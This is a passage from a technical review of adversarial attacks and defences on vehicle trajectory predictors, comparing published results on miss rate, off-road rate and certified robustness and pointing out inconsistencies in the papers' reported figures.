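Search is slightly stronger than Opt-end by ADE, but Opt-end is stronger by FDE, miss rate and off-road rate. The evidence comparing attacks is weaker than the evidence comparing predictors. Against Trajectron++ without a map, search is stronger by all four metrics, and against the two versions of AgentFormer the attacks are nearly equal. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a three-point gap in miss rate may not mean much.

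The clearest disagreement concerns a defence in which Cao and colleagues retrained AgentFormer on perturbed histories, once with search and once with Opt-init. The figures are again for clean data and for the Opt-init attack.

| Training | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.83 → 3.39 | 3.81 → 5.75 | 28.2 → 44.0 | 4.7 → 10.4 |
| With search | 2.69 → 2.81 | 5.82 → 5.92 | 37.8 → 42.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 |
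| With Opt-init | 2.38 → 2.54 | 5.03 → 5.21 | 35.1 → 36.4 | 8.1 → 8.9 |

Training with search lowered the attacked ADE by 17%, but it left the miss rate almost unchanged and raised the attacked off-road rate by a third, from 10.4% to 13.8%.

Training with Opt-init improved all four metrics under attack. The paper reports a 54% gain in robustness, which matches the share of the original increase in ADE that the training removed (0.85 of 1.56 m). The same calculation gives 48% for the miss rate, 28% for FDE and 26% for the off-road rate. But the training made the predictor worse on ordinary traffic, where its miss rate rose from 28.2% to 35.1% and its off-road rate from 4.7% to 8.1%.

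### The violation rate and the corrected baseline

To compare how realistic the attacks are, Cao and colleagues introduced the violation rate, the share of perturbed histories that turn more sharply than a car can:

$$\text{VR} = \frac{\text{perturbed histories that break the curvature limit}}{\text{all perturbed histories}}$$

(The supplement swaps the fraction's numerator and denominator.) In the main results, the rate is 9 to 14% for search and zero for both versions of AdvDO, because AdvDO always keeps the curvature within its bounds. In the planning-weighted results, the rate for search on the same four predictors is 11 to 19%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

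Cao and colleagues also built a corrected version of search, called search\*, with realistic limits and a bound on curvature. It had almost no effect on the miss rate:

| Predictor | Clean (%) | search (%) | search\* (%) | Opt-init (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer, map | 28.2 | 34.3 | 29.2 | 44.0 |
| AgentFormer, no map | 35.0 | 40.3 | 35.1 | 49.8 |
| Trajectron++, map | 35.1 | 44.4 | 36.3 | 57.2 |
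| Trajectron++, no map | 41.1 | 50.5 | 42.2 | 76.8 |

The correction removed 84 to 98% of the increase that search had caused. This is more likely to result from the way search handles a car's limits than from the limits themselves, since Opt-init also respects them and still raises the miss rate by 15 to 36 points. Search shrinks the whole perturbation whenever a path breaks a limit, so a single sharp kink can leave almost nothing of the attack. Cao and colleagues also ran every attack for 30 rounds, whereas Zhang and colleagues had used up to 100, so the results may understate what search can do.

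Opt-init leads partly because it can change the car's position and motion at the moment of the forecast. Opt-end, which can't change either, raised the miss rate of AgentFormer with a map only to 34.5%, about as much as the uncorrected search did.

A physically possible path can still be strange driving. Cao and colleagues showed 50 of their perturbed paths to five licensed drivers, who on average judged that 2.2 of them broke traffic rules. The drivers did not rate unmodified paths or paths from search, so there is no baseline for this 4.4% rate. Researchers still use physical constraints, as Schumann and colleagues did in a white-box attack in 2026.

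### The attacking vehicle and the others

A perturbed history can change the forecast for the vehicle that drives it and also the forecasts for vehicles nearby. Cao and colleagues report the two effects separately:

| Forecasts for | Predictor | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking vehicle | AgentFormer | 8.12 | 12.35 | 57.3 | 18.6 |
| Attacking vehicle | Trajectron++ | 8.75 | 13.27 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
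| Other vehicles | AgentFormer | 2.03 | 4.21 | 30.3 | 5.1 |
| Other vehicles | Trajectron++ | 1.98 | 4.68 | 43.0 | 8.7 |

The attack mostly affects the forecast of the attacker's trajectory. For other vehicles, the ADE of Trajectron++ is only 0.10 m above the clean value for its version with a map, but its miss rate is almost 8 points higher. This comparison is rough because the clean figures cover all vehicles, and the paper does not say which version of each predictor produced the separate results for the attacker and other vehicles.

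AgentFormer's ADE for the attacking vehicle was 8.12 m, but the miss rate shows that its forecasts were still accurate in 43% of cases. If those forecasts stayed within 2 m, the misses had a mean ADE of at least 12.7 m. The attack thus seems to fail in many cases and to cause very large errors in the rest.

AdvDO states that the attack causes a larger error on the attacking vehicle for AgentFormer than for Trajectron++, and suggests that AgentFormer is more vulnerable because it models time and interaction jointly. But in the paper's table, only the off-road rate is worse for AgentFormer, and the other three metrics are worse for Trajectron++.

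The split is also inconsistent with the main results. If the main results combined attacking and other vehicles, the share of attacking vehicles should be the same whichever metric it is calculated from. For AgentFormer with a map, the share is 22% when calculated from ADE and 51% when calculated from the miss rate. Cao and colleagues may have run separate attacks for the two goals, but they do not say so.

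### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

Cao and colleagues also reported versions of all four metrics that give more weight to forecasts that matter to the self-driving car. The method comes from *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021), in which Ivanovic and Pavone first learn a cost function from human driving. The function penalises leaving the lane, abrupt control inputs and coming close to other road users, among other things. They then compute how strongly this cost changes when the forecast for each road user changes. This sensitivity is high for a car merging just ahead and near zero for a parked car behind a wall.

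Let $g_a$ be the sensitivity for road user $a$, $m_a$ the ordinary metric for that road user, and $A$ the number of road users. The weighted metric is

$$\text{PI-metric} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a} f(g_a)\, m_a, \qquad \text{for example} \quad f(g_a) = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_{b} g_b}$$

On clean data, weighting lowers the ADE of AgentFormer with a map from 1.83 to 1.38 m and its miss rate from 28.2% to 20.5%, but raises its off-road rate from 4.7% to 22.8%.

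The example weighting above cannot produce these figures. Its weights lie between 1 and 2, so it could not lower any metric, and it could raise a 4.7% off-road rate to at most 9.4%. The same is true of the other general weighting that Ivanovic and Pavone suggest. Cao and colleagues must have used a different weighting, but they do not state it.

If the weighted rate is an ordinary weighted average, off-road forecasts must have carried about six times the weight of on-road ones. For example, if one of twenty forecasts is off the road, the plain rate is 5%. If that forecast has a weight of 6 and the others have a weight of 1, the weighted rate is 6/25, or 24%.

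Cao and colleagues do not explain why off-road forecasts would matter so much more. Perhaps some of them cross the self-driving car's lane before leaving the road on the far side, which would greatly disrupt the car's plan. The fall in ADE is easier to understand, because Ivanovic and Pavone found that the most probable forecasts of Trajectron++ were most accurate for the vehicles that influenced the plan most.

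The weighted off-road rate of 22.8% is therefore not the share of forecasts that leave the road, and it is comparable only with other weighted figures from the same study. Under Opt-init, the weighted rate rises to 29.0%, a relative increase of 27%, while the plain rate increases by 121%.

Weighting also removes some of the disagreements between metrics. With maps and under Opt-init, AgentFormer does better than Trajectron++ on all four weighted metrics, including ADE (2.05 m against 2.11 m). For Trajectron++ with a map, search now ranks above Opt-end on all four, although the off-road rates differ by only 0.2 points. But weighting introduces a new disagreement when the predictors have no maps. Trajectron++ then does better on weighted FDE (4.26 m against 5.91 m), while AgentFormer does better on the other three metrics.

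### What happened to the self-driving car

Cao and colleagues then connected a predictor to two planners and counted how often the car collided or left the road. The first is a rule-based planner from *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021). It follows the centre of the lane and cannot change lanes. The second samples a wider range of paths and uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the car's motion over a short horizon.

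In the open-loop test, the car makes one six-second plan and follows it to the end. In the closed-loop test it makes a new plan every half second, and the attacker has to mislead six consecutive forecasts with one continuous path. The counts are out of 150:

| Outcome | Rule-based, open-loop | MPC, open-loop | Rule-based, closed-loop | MPC, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
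| Off the road | – | 43 | – | 23 |

The rule-based planner never left the road, because it always keeps to a lane. It had more collisions, partly because it cannot swerve to avoid an oncoming car. Replanning reduced both kinds of failure, but 7 to 12 collisions remained.

The table doesn't include results without an attack, so it doesn't show how many of these failures the attack caused. Rempe and colleagues tested the rule-based planner on unmodified nuScenes traffic, and it collided in 1.2% of one set of scenarios and 4.6% of another. At those rates, it would collide in about 2 to 7 of 150 scenarios without an attack, so the attack would account for about 5 to 10 of the 12 collisions in the closed-loop test. This estimate is rough because their version of the planner used simpler forecasts and replanned five times a second. The MPC planner's 43 departures from the road have no baseline.

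The other vehicles in these tests replay their recorded movements and do not react. In one of the paper's examples, the attack makes the self-driving car stop and a vehicle hits it from behind, though a real driver might have braked in time. The simulation may also miss crashes that drivers' reactions would cause, such as a surprised driver swerving into someone else.

The planner tests show that perturbations of this kind can coincide with crashes and off-road driving, but they provide little evidence on whether a high miss rate or off-road rate is a sign of such failures. The paper does not name the predictor used in these tests, report either rate for them, or say whether the scenes with collisions were also the scenes with misses. Judging whether the miss rate is a useful warning would require comparing how often the car crashes after a miss and after a hit.

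The off-road rate in the main results also describes forecasts for other road users, not the self-driving car's own path. The rule-based planner stayed on the road no matter how many forecasts left it. The MPC planner left the road in 29% of open-loop cases, which is higher than any predictor's unweighted off-road rate under attack.

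## RobustTraj: reporting the two rates for a defended predictor

In AdvDO, retraining AgentFormer on perturbed histories made it more robust but raised its miss rate on ordinary traffic from 28% to 35%. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), by much the same group, introduced RobustTraj, a training method that avoids most of this increase. Under their attack with a perturbation budget of 1 m, the ordinary AgentFormer missed in 88% of cases and the one trained with RobustTraj in 51%. The off-road rate fell from 30% to 7%.

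### How the defence works

Adversarial training alternates between an attack, which searches for the perturbation that most increases the current predictor's error, and a training step, which adjusts the predictor to reduce its error on that perturbed input.

The predictors in this study make the first step difficult because they use random numbers. AgentFormer and Social-GAN, an older predictor, combine the vehicle's history $x$ with a random code $z$, and each draw of $z$ gives a different mode. The direction in which an attack should push the input can therefore change from one draw to the next. RobustTraj's deterministic attack replaces the random code with its average value $\hat{z}$, so that the same input always gives the same forecast:

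$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \hat{y}(x+\delta, \hat{z}) - y \rVert^2$$

The second step minimises a sum of three terms:

$$L(x+\delta,\, y) + L(x,\, y) + \beta\, \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x) \rVert, \qquad \beta = 0.1$$

$L$ is the predictor's usual training loss. The first term applies $L$ to the perturbed history, and the second, the clean-data term, applies it to the original history. The third term is a regulariser that keeps the predictor's internal encoding $f$ of the perturbed history close to its encoding of the original.

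The last two terms are included because a model trained only on perturbed inputs may learn to ignore its inputs. Cao and colleagues showed this with a model trained to complete a handwritten digit from its top-left quarter. When an attack altered the quarters during training, the model drew digits that depended only on the random code.

Finally, RobustTraj augments the training data with artificial traffic. A vehicle model like the one in AdvDO generates paths that drift forwards, backwards, left or right within the lane.

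Cao and colleagues added these parts one at a time to mini-AgentFormer, a smaller version without a map. The table gives ADE in metres for a perturbation budget of 1 m.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Adversarial, random codes | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Adversarial, deterministic attack | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| + regulariser | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| + clean-data term | 2.19 | 3.83 |
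| + augmentation (full RobustTraj) | 2.11 | 3.82 |

The deterministic attack accounts for most of the gain in robustness. The other parts mainly recover accuracy on ordinary traffic.

### Clean and attacked figures at two budgets

The tests use nuScenes, five modes and 20 rounds of search per attack. Every metric has a clean and an attacked value for each of two budgets $\varepsilon$, 0.5 m and 1.0 m. The budget limits each coordinate separately, so a position can move up to 1.4 m diagonally when $\varepsilon$ is 1 m.

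Unlike AdvDO, this attack does not require a path that a car could drive. AgentFormer's clean miss rate is almost the same in both papers, but its miss rate under attack is 88% here and 44% in AdvDO.

AgentFormer's ADE was 1.86 m on clean data, and the attack raised it to 5.09 m at the smaller budget and 8.57 m at the larger one. With RobustTraj, ADE under attack was 2.73 m at the smaller budget and 2.86 m at the larger one, and clean ADE was 1.91 and 1.95 m. A predictor's clean error cannot depend on the attacker's budget, so Cao and colleagues presumably trained a separate version for each budget. The small rise from 2.73 to 2.86 m therefore doesn't show how much one predictor's error grows with the budget.

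The paper's appendix gives the miss rate and off-road rate for all three predictors. The figures below are percentages for the 0.5 m and 1.0 m budgets. The two smoothing defences come from a 2022 study by Zhang, Hu and colleagues.

| Predictor and training | Miss rate, clean | Miss rate, attacked | Off-road rate, clean | Off-road rate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentFormer** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 29 / 29 | 66 / 88 | 4 / 4 | 16 / 30 |
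| Adversarial, random codes | 39 / 38 | 51 / 69 | 6 / 6 | 13 / 22 |
| Smoothing at test time | 37 / 37 | 58 / 77 | 5 / 5 | 14 / 26 |
| Perturbed data and smoothing in training | 33 / 33 | 54 / 70 | 5 / 5 | 13 / 24 |
| RobustTraj | 29 / 31 | 46 / 51 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 7 |
| **mini-AgentFormer** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 33 / 33 | 77 / 93 | 8 / 8 | 28 / 45 |
| Adversarial, random codes | 45 / 45 | 60 / 70 | 11 / 10 | 22 / 34 |
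| Smoothing at test time | 48 / 50 | 56 / 65 | 11 / 11 | 20 / 32 |
| Perturbed data and smoothing in training | 39 / 40 | 65 / 77 | 9 / 9 | 22 / 37 |
| RobustTraj | 34 / 36 | 54 / 54 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 11 |
| **Social-GAN** | | | | |
| Ordinary | 40 / 40 | 85 / 99 | 14 / 14 | 52 / 60 |
| Adversarial, random codes | 53 / 53 | 63 / 77 | 19 / 19 | 39 / 44 |
| Smoothing at test time | 51 / 51 | 74 / 85 | 19 / 19 | 45 / 52 |
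| Perturbed data and smoothing in training | 47 / 46 | 66 / 81 | 17 / 17 | 41 / 49 |
| RobustTraj | 41 / 42 | 60 / 62 | 15 / 15 | 24 / 29 |

The paper's headline result, a 46% reduction in AgentFormer's error under attack, is for ADE at 0.5 m. The same calculation gives reductions of 30% in the miss rate and 69% in the off-road rate.

### Whether the rates rank the defences as ADE does

Under attack, RobustTraj ranks first and ordinary training last by ADE, miss rate and off-road rate, for every predictor and budget. The order of the other defences is also mostly the same across these measures. The clearest exception is mini-AgentFormer at 1 m, where training with perturbed data and smoothing ranks third by ADE but fifth by FDE and both rates.

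The measures differ more in the size of the differences they show. For mini-AgentFormer attacked at 0.5 m, smoothing at test time gives a miss rate only two percentage points above RobustTraj's (56% against 54%), but its off-road rate is twice as high and its ADE is 4.96 m against 3.69 m.

Smoothing also has a much higher clean miss rate than RobustTraj (48% compared with 34%). Under attack, the rate rises by 8 points to 56% for smoothing and by 20 points to 54% for RobustTraj. Reporting only the increase would make smoothing look more robust, although the smoothed predictor misses more often both with and without an attack.

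With RobustTraj, AgentFormer's off-road rate rises only from 4% to 7% at the larger budget, while its miss rate rises from 31% to 51%. Most of the new errors seem to be on the road, for example too far ahead or in the wrong lane, so the off-road rate alone would make the defence look almost fully effective. The off-road rate also hardly distinguishes the six other defences on AgentFormer at 0.5 m, which all score 13% or 14%, while their miss rates range from 51% to 59%.

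It is also unclear which predicted paths the off-road rate covers. The nuScenes rate counts every path, but Cao and colleagues write that they computed all four metrics with the best of five. If they checked only the closest path, the other four could leave the road without affecting the rate.

The paper also tests AgentFormer with an MPC planner, under an attack with a 1 m budget. The planner had 10 collisions with the ordinary version of AgentFormer and none with the RobustTraj version. The paper does not give the number of scenarios, so the collision rates are unknown.

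### How best-of-five scoring hides damage

Suppose a car drives straight through a junction and the predictor outputs five modes. One attack sends four of them down a side road and leaves the fifth unchanged. A second attack shifts all five slightly. The table gives each mode's largest distance from the true path.

| Input | Largest error of each mode (m) | Result at 2 m | Mean of the five (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
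| Clean | 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 | Hit | 1.0 |
| First attack | 0.5, 15, 15, 15, 15 | Hit | 12.1 |
| Second attack | 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.1 | Miss | 2.1 |

The first attack is far more dangerous. If a self-driving car were waiting to pull out, four out of five of its forecasts would show the approaching car turning off before reaching it. But only the second attack counts as a success under the miss rate, and the off-road rate is zero for both because the side road is also drivable.

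If a predictor draws its five modes at random and each independently has a probability $m$ of being a miss, all five miss with probability $m^5$. Because of this masking, an attack that raises $m$ from 40% to 80% raises the best-of-five miss rate only from 1% to 33%.

Best-of-$k$ scores also reward a predictor for spreading its modes widely, as Deo and Trivedi pointed out. *Safety-compliant Generative Adversarial Networks for Human Trajectory Forecasting* (2022) used a hand-made predictor to test how easy such a score is to exploit. The predictor took a pedestrian's last velocity and fanned out 20 evenly spaced paths. It did about as well as leading models on best-of-20 distance, but its collisions showed that it was poor. A defence could likewise lower the attacked miss rate just by spreading the modes more widely. Reporting the mean error of all five modes as well would reveal this.

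### When a low attacked rate means a weak attack

Random codes can also weaken the attack. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a cyclist will pass a parked van on the left or on the right, depending on which code is drawn. For one draw, the attack increases the error by shifting the past positions to the left, and for the other by shifting them to the right. If the attack takes 20 steps of 5 cm in the same direction, it uses its full budget of 1 m. If the direction is random at each step, the typical shift is only $0.05 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ m. The paper would still report a budget of 1 m, and the predictor would look robust.

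Cao and colleagues also tested their predictors with the older "search" attack of Zhang, Hu and colleagues. These are the ADE figures for AgentFormer, in metres, at a budget of 1 m:

| Training | Clean | Older attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.86 | 3.34 | 8.57 |
| Adversarial, random codes | 2.56 | 3.52 | 6.81 |
| Perturbed data and smoothing in training | 2.13 | 3.44 | 6.62 |
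| RobustTraj | 1.95 | 2.21 | 2.86 |

The two middle defences look worse than no defence under the older attack, but they reduce the error by more than a fifth under the newer one. Part of the gap between the attacks comes from the older one's limits on speed and acceleration rather than from a poorer search. The paper gives no miss rates or off-road rates for the older attack.

### Why an attacked miss rate is a lower bound

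Let $M(x)$ be 1 if the forecast from input $x$ is a miss and 0 otherwise, with any random codes held fixed. If the attack finds the perturbation $\hat\delta_n$ for case $n$, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M(x_n + \hat\delta_n) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} M(x_n+\delta)$$

The left side is the attacked miss rate and the right side is the worst-case miss rate. Every miss the attack finds proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but one may also exist for a hit, because the search can fail to find it.

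RobustTraj's miss rate of 51% under attack is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. Cao and colleagues found that the error levelled off after about 20 rounds, but a search can level off below the true maximum. Their attack also maximises the error of a single path, the one from the average code, whereas the miss rate depends on the best of five. An attack that targeted all five could find more misses, and one that pushed paths towards the kerb could find a higher off-road rate.

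In *TrajPAC*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested 15 pedestrian cases with shifts of up to 3 cm, looking for a best-of-20 ADE above 1 m. In most of the AgentFormer cases where their sampling method found such an error, a gradient attack did not, although the two methods' errors differed by only 0.18 m on average. A slightly weaker attack can therefore change a rate a lot when many cases are close to the threshold.

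### Certified bounds from the other side

Certification gives an upper bound on the damage a perturbation can do. The usual method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy inputs only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one, which limits how much the combined forecast can change.

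*Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) takes the median forecast from 100 noisy copies of the input and computes a region that each predicted point cannot leave under any perturbation with a total size of up to 0.1 m. For the pedestrian predictor EqMotion, the smoothed version had an FDE of 1.14 m and a collision rate of 10.6% without a perturbation. The certified upper bounds were 2.07 m and 57%. The worst-case collision rate is therefore somewhere between 10.6% and 57%, a wide range for such a small perturbation.

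Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something closer to a miss rate. In their main test, a pedestrian forecast is safe if the closest of 20 paths has an ADE of at most $s$ = 2 m. They add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the past positions 10,000 times and count how often the forecast is safe. From this they compute $p$, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that it is. If $p$ is above one half, the certified radius is

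$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma$ = 0.3 m, a $p$ of 0.84 gives a radius of 0.30 m and a $p$ of 0.99 gives 0.70 m. For any perturbation within the radius, at least half of the noisy copies still give a safe forecast. The guarantee applies to this majority of the noisy copies, and the original predictor has no such guarantee.

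The radius limits the total perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of all squared shifts. With eight past positions, a radius of 0.73 m allows a 0.26 m shift in each. Allowing a 1 m shift in each position would require a radius of 2.8 m, so readers cannot compare a TrajRS radius directly with RobustTraj's budgets.

A stricter version counts a noisy copy only if at least 99% of its predicted paths are within $s$. The table gives certified radii in metres for one pedestrian, with $\sigma$ = 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy copies. A dash means the method could not certify any radius.

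| Safety limit $s$ | Trajectron++ | MID | AgentFormer | MemoNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | – | – |
| 3 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 4 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 5 m | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

The repeated 0.73 is an upper limit, because the formula cannot give a radius much above 2.4$\sigma$ even if all 1,000 copies are safe. The dash for AgentFormer does not prove that a damaging perturbation exists, and results for a single pedestrian are weak evidence about which predictor is more robust in general.

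Zhang and colleagues report the certified safety rate, the share of test cases with a safe forecast and a certified radius of at least $r$. One minus this share is an upper bound on a kind of worst-case miss rate, although that miss rate uses a limit on ADE, which is looser than nuScenes' limit on the error at every step. They compared the certified rates of smoothed predictors with the results of gradient attacks on the original predictors. The comparison suggests that smoothing helps, but it does not give a lower and an upper bound for the same predictor, which would require attacking the smoothed predictors too.

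A certificate of this kind gives no bound on the off-road rate. TrajRS measures distance from the true path without using a map, so a car's forecast can be within 1.5 m of the true path and still be off the road. The best-of-20 version also restricts only one of the 20 paths, whereas the off-road rate normally counts them all.

The formula for $R$ works for any yes-or-no outcome, so researchers could certify that all of a predictor's paths stay on the road. They would need a map and new samples. The result would bound the share of scenes with an off-road path rather than the share of paths that are off-road. Researchers could instead check whether the regions computed by Bahari and colleagues lie entirely on the road. But for EqMotion those regions extended about 1 m from the final predicted point, so many accurate forecasts near a kerb would fail the check. Neither approach would cover changes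 to the map.

For vehicles, Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing with 20 noisy copies but left certified guarantees to future work. On German roundabouts, smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s ADE under attack from 6.34 to 2.71 m at a budget of 1 m, but raised its clean ADE from 0.12 to 0.34 m. They did not report a miss rate or an off-road rate.

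## SA-Attack and DTP-Attack: the same accuracy with different rates

Neither SA-Attack nor *DTP-Attack* states how far off a forecast must be to count as a miss. Yin and colleagues published SA-Attack in 2024, and some of the same researchers published *DTP-Attack* in March 2026. Both papers test GRIP++ and Trajectron++ on nuScenes and Apolloscape, with 100 random scenarios per dataset, and score only the most probable mode.

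The two papers report nearly identical distance errors without an attack, but their miss rates and off-road rates often differ. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, the miss rate is 2% in one paper and 8% in the other, and the off-road rate is 0.3% in one and 2.2% in the other.

### How the two attacks work

SA-Attack is a white-box attack with two stages. The first stage starts from 20 random perturbations and uses the model's gradients for up to 50 rounds to search for the shifts, of up to 1 m per position, that most increase the prediction error. The resulting path may be impossible for a car to drive.

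The second stage therefore simulates a car that follows this path by pure pursuit, a standard steering method in which the car aims at a point farther along it. The simulated car ends at the vehicle's first recorded position after the history, so the altered history joins smoothly onto the recorded future. Yin and colleagues added this because AdvDO's paths drift away from the recorded one and leave a visible jump at the join.

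The name stands for "speed-adaptive". At speed $v$, the car aims at a point $p = 2v$ metres ahead. If the path is $h$ metres to the side of the car's heading at that distance, the car aims for the curvature

$$\kappa = \frac{2h}{p^2} = \frac{h}{2v^2}$$

The sideways acceleration $v^2\kappa$ is then $h/2$ at any speed, so an offset of 1 m requires only a gentle 0.5 m/s². The highest acceleration in any SA-Attack path was 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the paths from "search", the attack Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, had accelerations above 6 m/s², which Yin and colleagues take as the usual limit for an ordinary car.

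DTP-Attack is a black-box attack that needs to know only whether each input pushes the forecast's error past a preset target. It starts with a large random perturbation that does so, then moves the perturbed path back towards the original in small steps while keeping the error past the target. In one example with Trajectron++ on Apolloscape, the perturbation shrank from 9.48 m to 1.20 m after 24 queries and to 0.29 m after 2,007.

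SA-Attack thus limits the perturbation and looks for a large error, whereas DTP-Attack fixes the error and looks for a small perturbation.

### The clean and attacked scores

The first table gives the scores without an attack. In each cell, the SA-Attack paper's figure comes first and the DTP-Attack paper's second.

| Predictor and dataset | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
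|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 4.34 / 4.34 | 10.39 / 10.3 | 21 / 16 | 3.7 / 3.6 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 1.66 / 1.66 | 3.18 / 3.18 | 2 / 8 | 0.3 / 2.2 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 3.84 / 3.84 | 11.26 / 11.2 | 19 / 14 | 1.6 / 1.6 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 0 / 3 | 0.0 / 1.5 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 1.99 / 1.99 | 5.38 / 5.37 | 2 / 2 | 0.3 / 0.3 |

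Two random draws of 100 scenarios would be very unlikely to give the same ADE to two decimals five times. The papers therefore probably use the same trained predictors and scenarios. If so, sampling error cannot explain the different rates.

The scenarios may go back further, to Zhang and colleagues, whose clean FDEs for the same five combinations are all within 0.1 m of these. The later ADEs, however, are 16 to 28% lower than theirs. One possible reason is that the papers use different formulas for ADE. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an average of root mean squared errors, which gives large errors more weight than a plain mean does. For errors of 1 m and 7 m, the plain mean is 4 m and the root mean square is 5 m.

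The DTP-Attack paper reports lower miss rates than the SA-Attack paper in two of the nuScenes rows and higher ones in both Apolloscape rows. If the miss rates come from the same forecasts as the distance errors, two fixed limits on the same distance can't explain this pattern, because the paper with the lower limit would have a miss rate at least as high as the other's in every row. At least one paper may use a different limit for each dataset, or one may measure the final distance and the other the average.

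These are the scores under each paper's own attack, in the same order:

| Predictor and dataset | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Miss rate (%) | Off-road rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 7.43 / 8.27 | 16.04 / 18.95 | 42 / 45 | 8.5 / 15.3 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 3.93 / 4.68 | 7.01 / 8.09 | 26 / 61 | 5.3 / 28.1 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 7.31 / 8.15 | 17.92 / 19.4 | 56 / 42 | 8.6 / 12.9 |
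| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | 4.28 / 4.23 | 7.37 / 8.71 | 28 / 55 | 8.1 / 24.4 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 5.34 / 4.05 | 10.83 / 10.24 | 9 / 24 | 2.2 / 5.9 |

Averaged over the five rows, the two attacks look about equally strong by ADE (5.66 m and 5.88 m). DTP-Attack looks 1.4 times as strong by miss rate (45% against 32%) and 2.6 times as strong by off-road rate (17.3% against 6.5%). Some of the difference in rates may be real, because two attacks with the same average error can spread it differently over the cases. But the rates on Apolloscape differ even without an attack, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from how misses and off-road predictions were counted.

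The choice of paper also affects which predictor looks more vulnerable. Yin and colleagues concluded that Trajectron++ is more sensitive to attack than GRIP++, and on nuScenes its miss rate rose by 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRIP++. In the DTP-Attack paper, the miss rate rose by 28 points for Trajectron++ and 29 for GRIP++.

### Why the miss threshold cannot be the usual 2 metres

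Yin and colleagues define the miss rate as the number of trajectories "not correctly predicted" divided by the total number of trajectories, but they don't say what makes a prediction correct. They say they chose their metrics because trajectory prediction has no yes-or-no test of whether an attack succeeded, yet a miss rate needs a yes-or-no test for every forecast. *DTP-Attack* doesn't define the miss rate. Its closest statement to a definition is that most predictions under attack on Apolloscape exceed acceptable error thresholds.

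The miss rate in the SA-Attack paper cannot be based on the 2 m rule of the nuScenes and Argoverse benchmarks. On clean Apolloscape data, Trajectron++ has a miss rate of 0% and a mean FDE of 2.24 m. Under a 2 m rule, a miss rate of 0% would mean that every final error was below 2 m, so the mean would be below 2 m too.

The same reasoning works when some forecasts do miss. Let $m$ be the miss rate, $d$ the threshold and $F_{\text{miss}}$ the mean final error of the missed cases. The hits have final errors of at most $d$, so

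$$\text{FDE} \le (1-m)\,d + m\,F_{\text{miss}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad F_{\text{miss}} \ge \frac{\text{FDE} - (1-m)\,d}{m}$$

Trajectron++ with a map has an FDE of 5.38 m and a miss rate of 2% on nuScenes. If $d$ = 2 m, the final error in the missed cases would have to average at least (5.38 − 0.98 × 2) / 0.02 = 171 m. For a car moving at 17.2 m/s, the highest speed that Zhang and colleagues allowed on nuScenes, a forecast that left it standing still would be wrong by only 103 m after six seconds.

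This is the smallest possible mean final error of the missed cases, in metres, for each clean result under a 2 m rule:

| Predictor and dataset | SA-Attack paper | DTP-Attack paper |
|---|---|---|
| GRIP++, nuScenes | 42 | 54 |
| GRIP++, Apolloscape | 61 | 17 |
| Trajectron++, nuScenes | 51 | 68 |
| Trajectron++, Apolloscape | impossible | 10 |
| Trajectron++ with map, nuScenes | 171 | 171 |

These values are all minimums, because they assume that every hit is off by exactly 2 m. The 10 m in the last column looks realistic, but it rises to 42 m if the hits are off by 1 m on average. The DTP-Attack paper's figures are barely compatible with a 2 m rule on Apolloscape and incompatible with it on nuScenes.

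The calculation rests on several assumptions, and some of them could fail:

- The miss rate and the FDE must describe the same forecasts. Trajectron++ outputs several modes, so the miss rate might count the best of them while the FDE uses the most probable. GRIP++ outputs only one path, however, and its misses on Apolloscape would still have to average 61 m in three seconds. A car at the speed limit that Zhang and colleagues set for that dataset covers 63 m in that time.
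- The printed percentages may be rounded. If the 0% for Trajectron++ stood for 0.5%, the 2 m rule would no longer be strictly impossible, but the misses would have to average 50 m. If the 2% for the version with a map stood for 2.5%, its misses would have to average 137 m.
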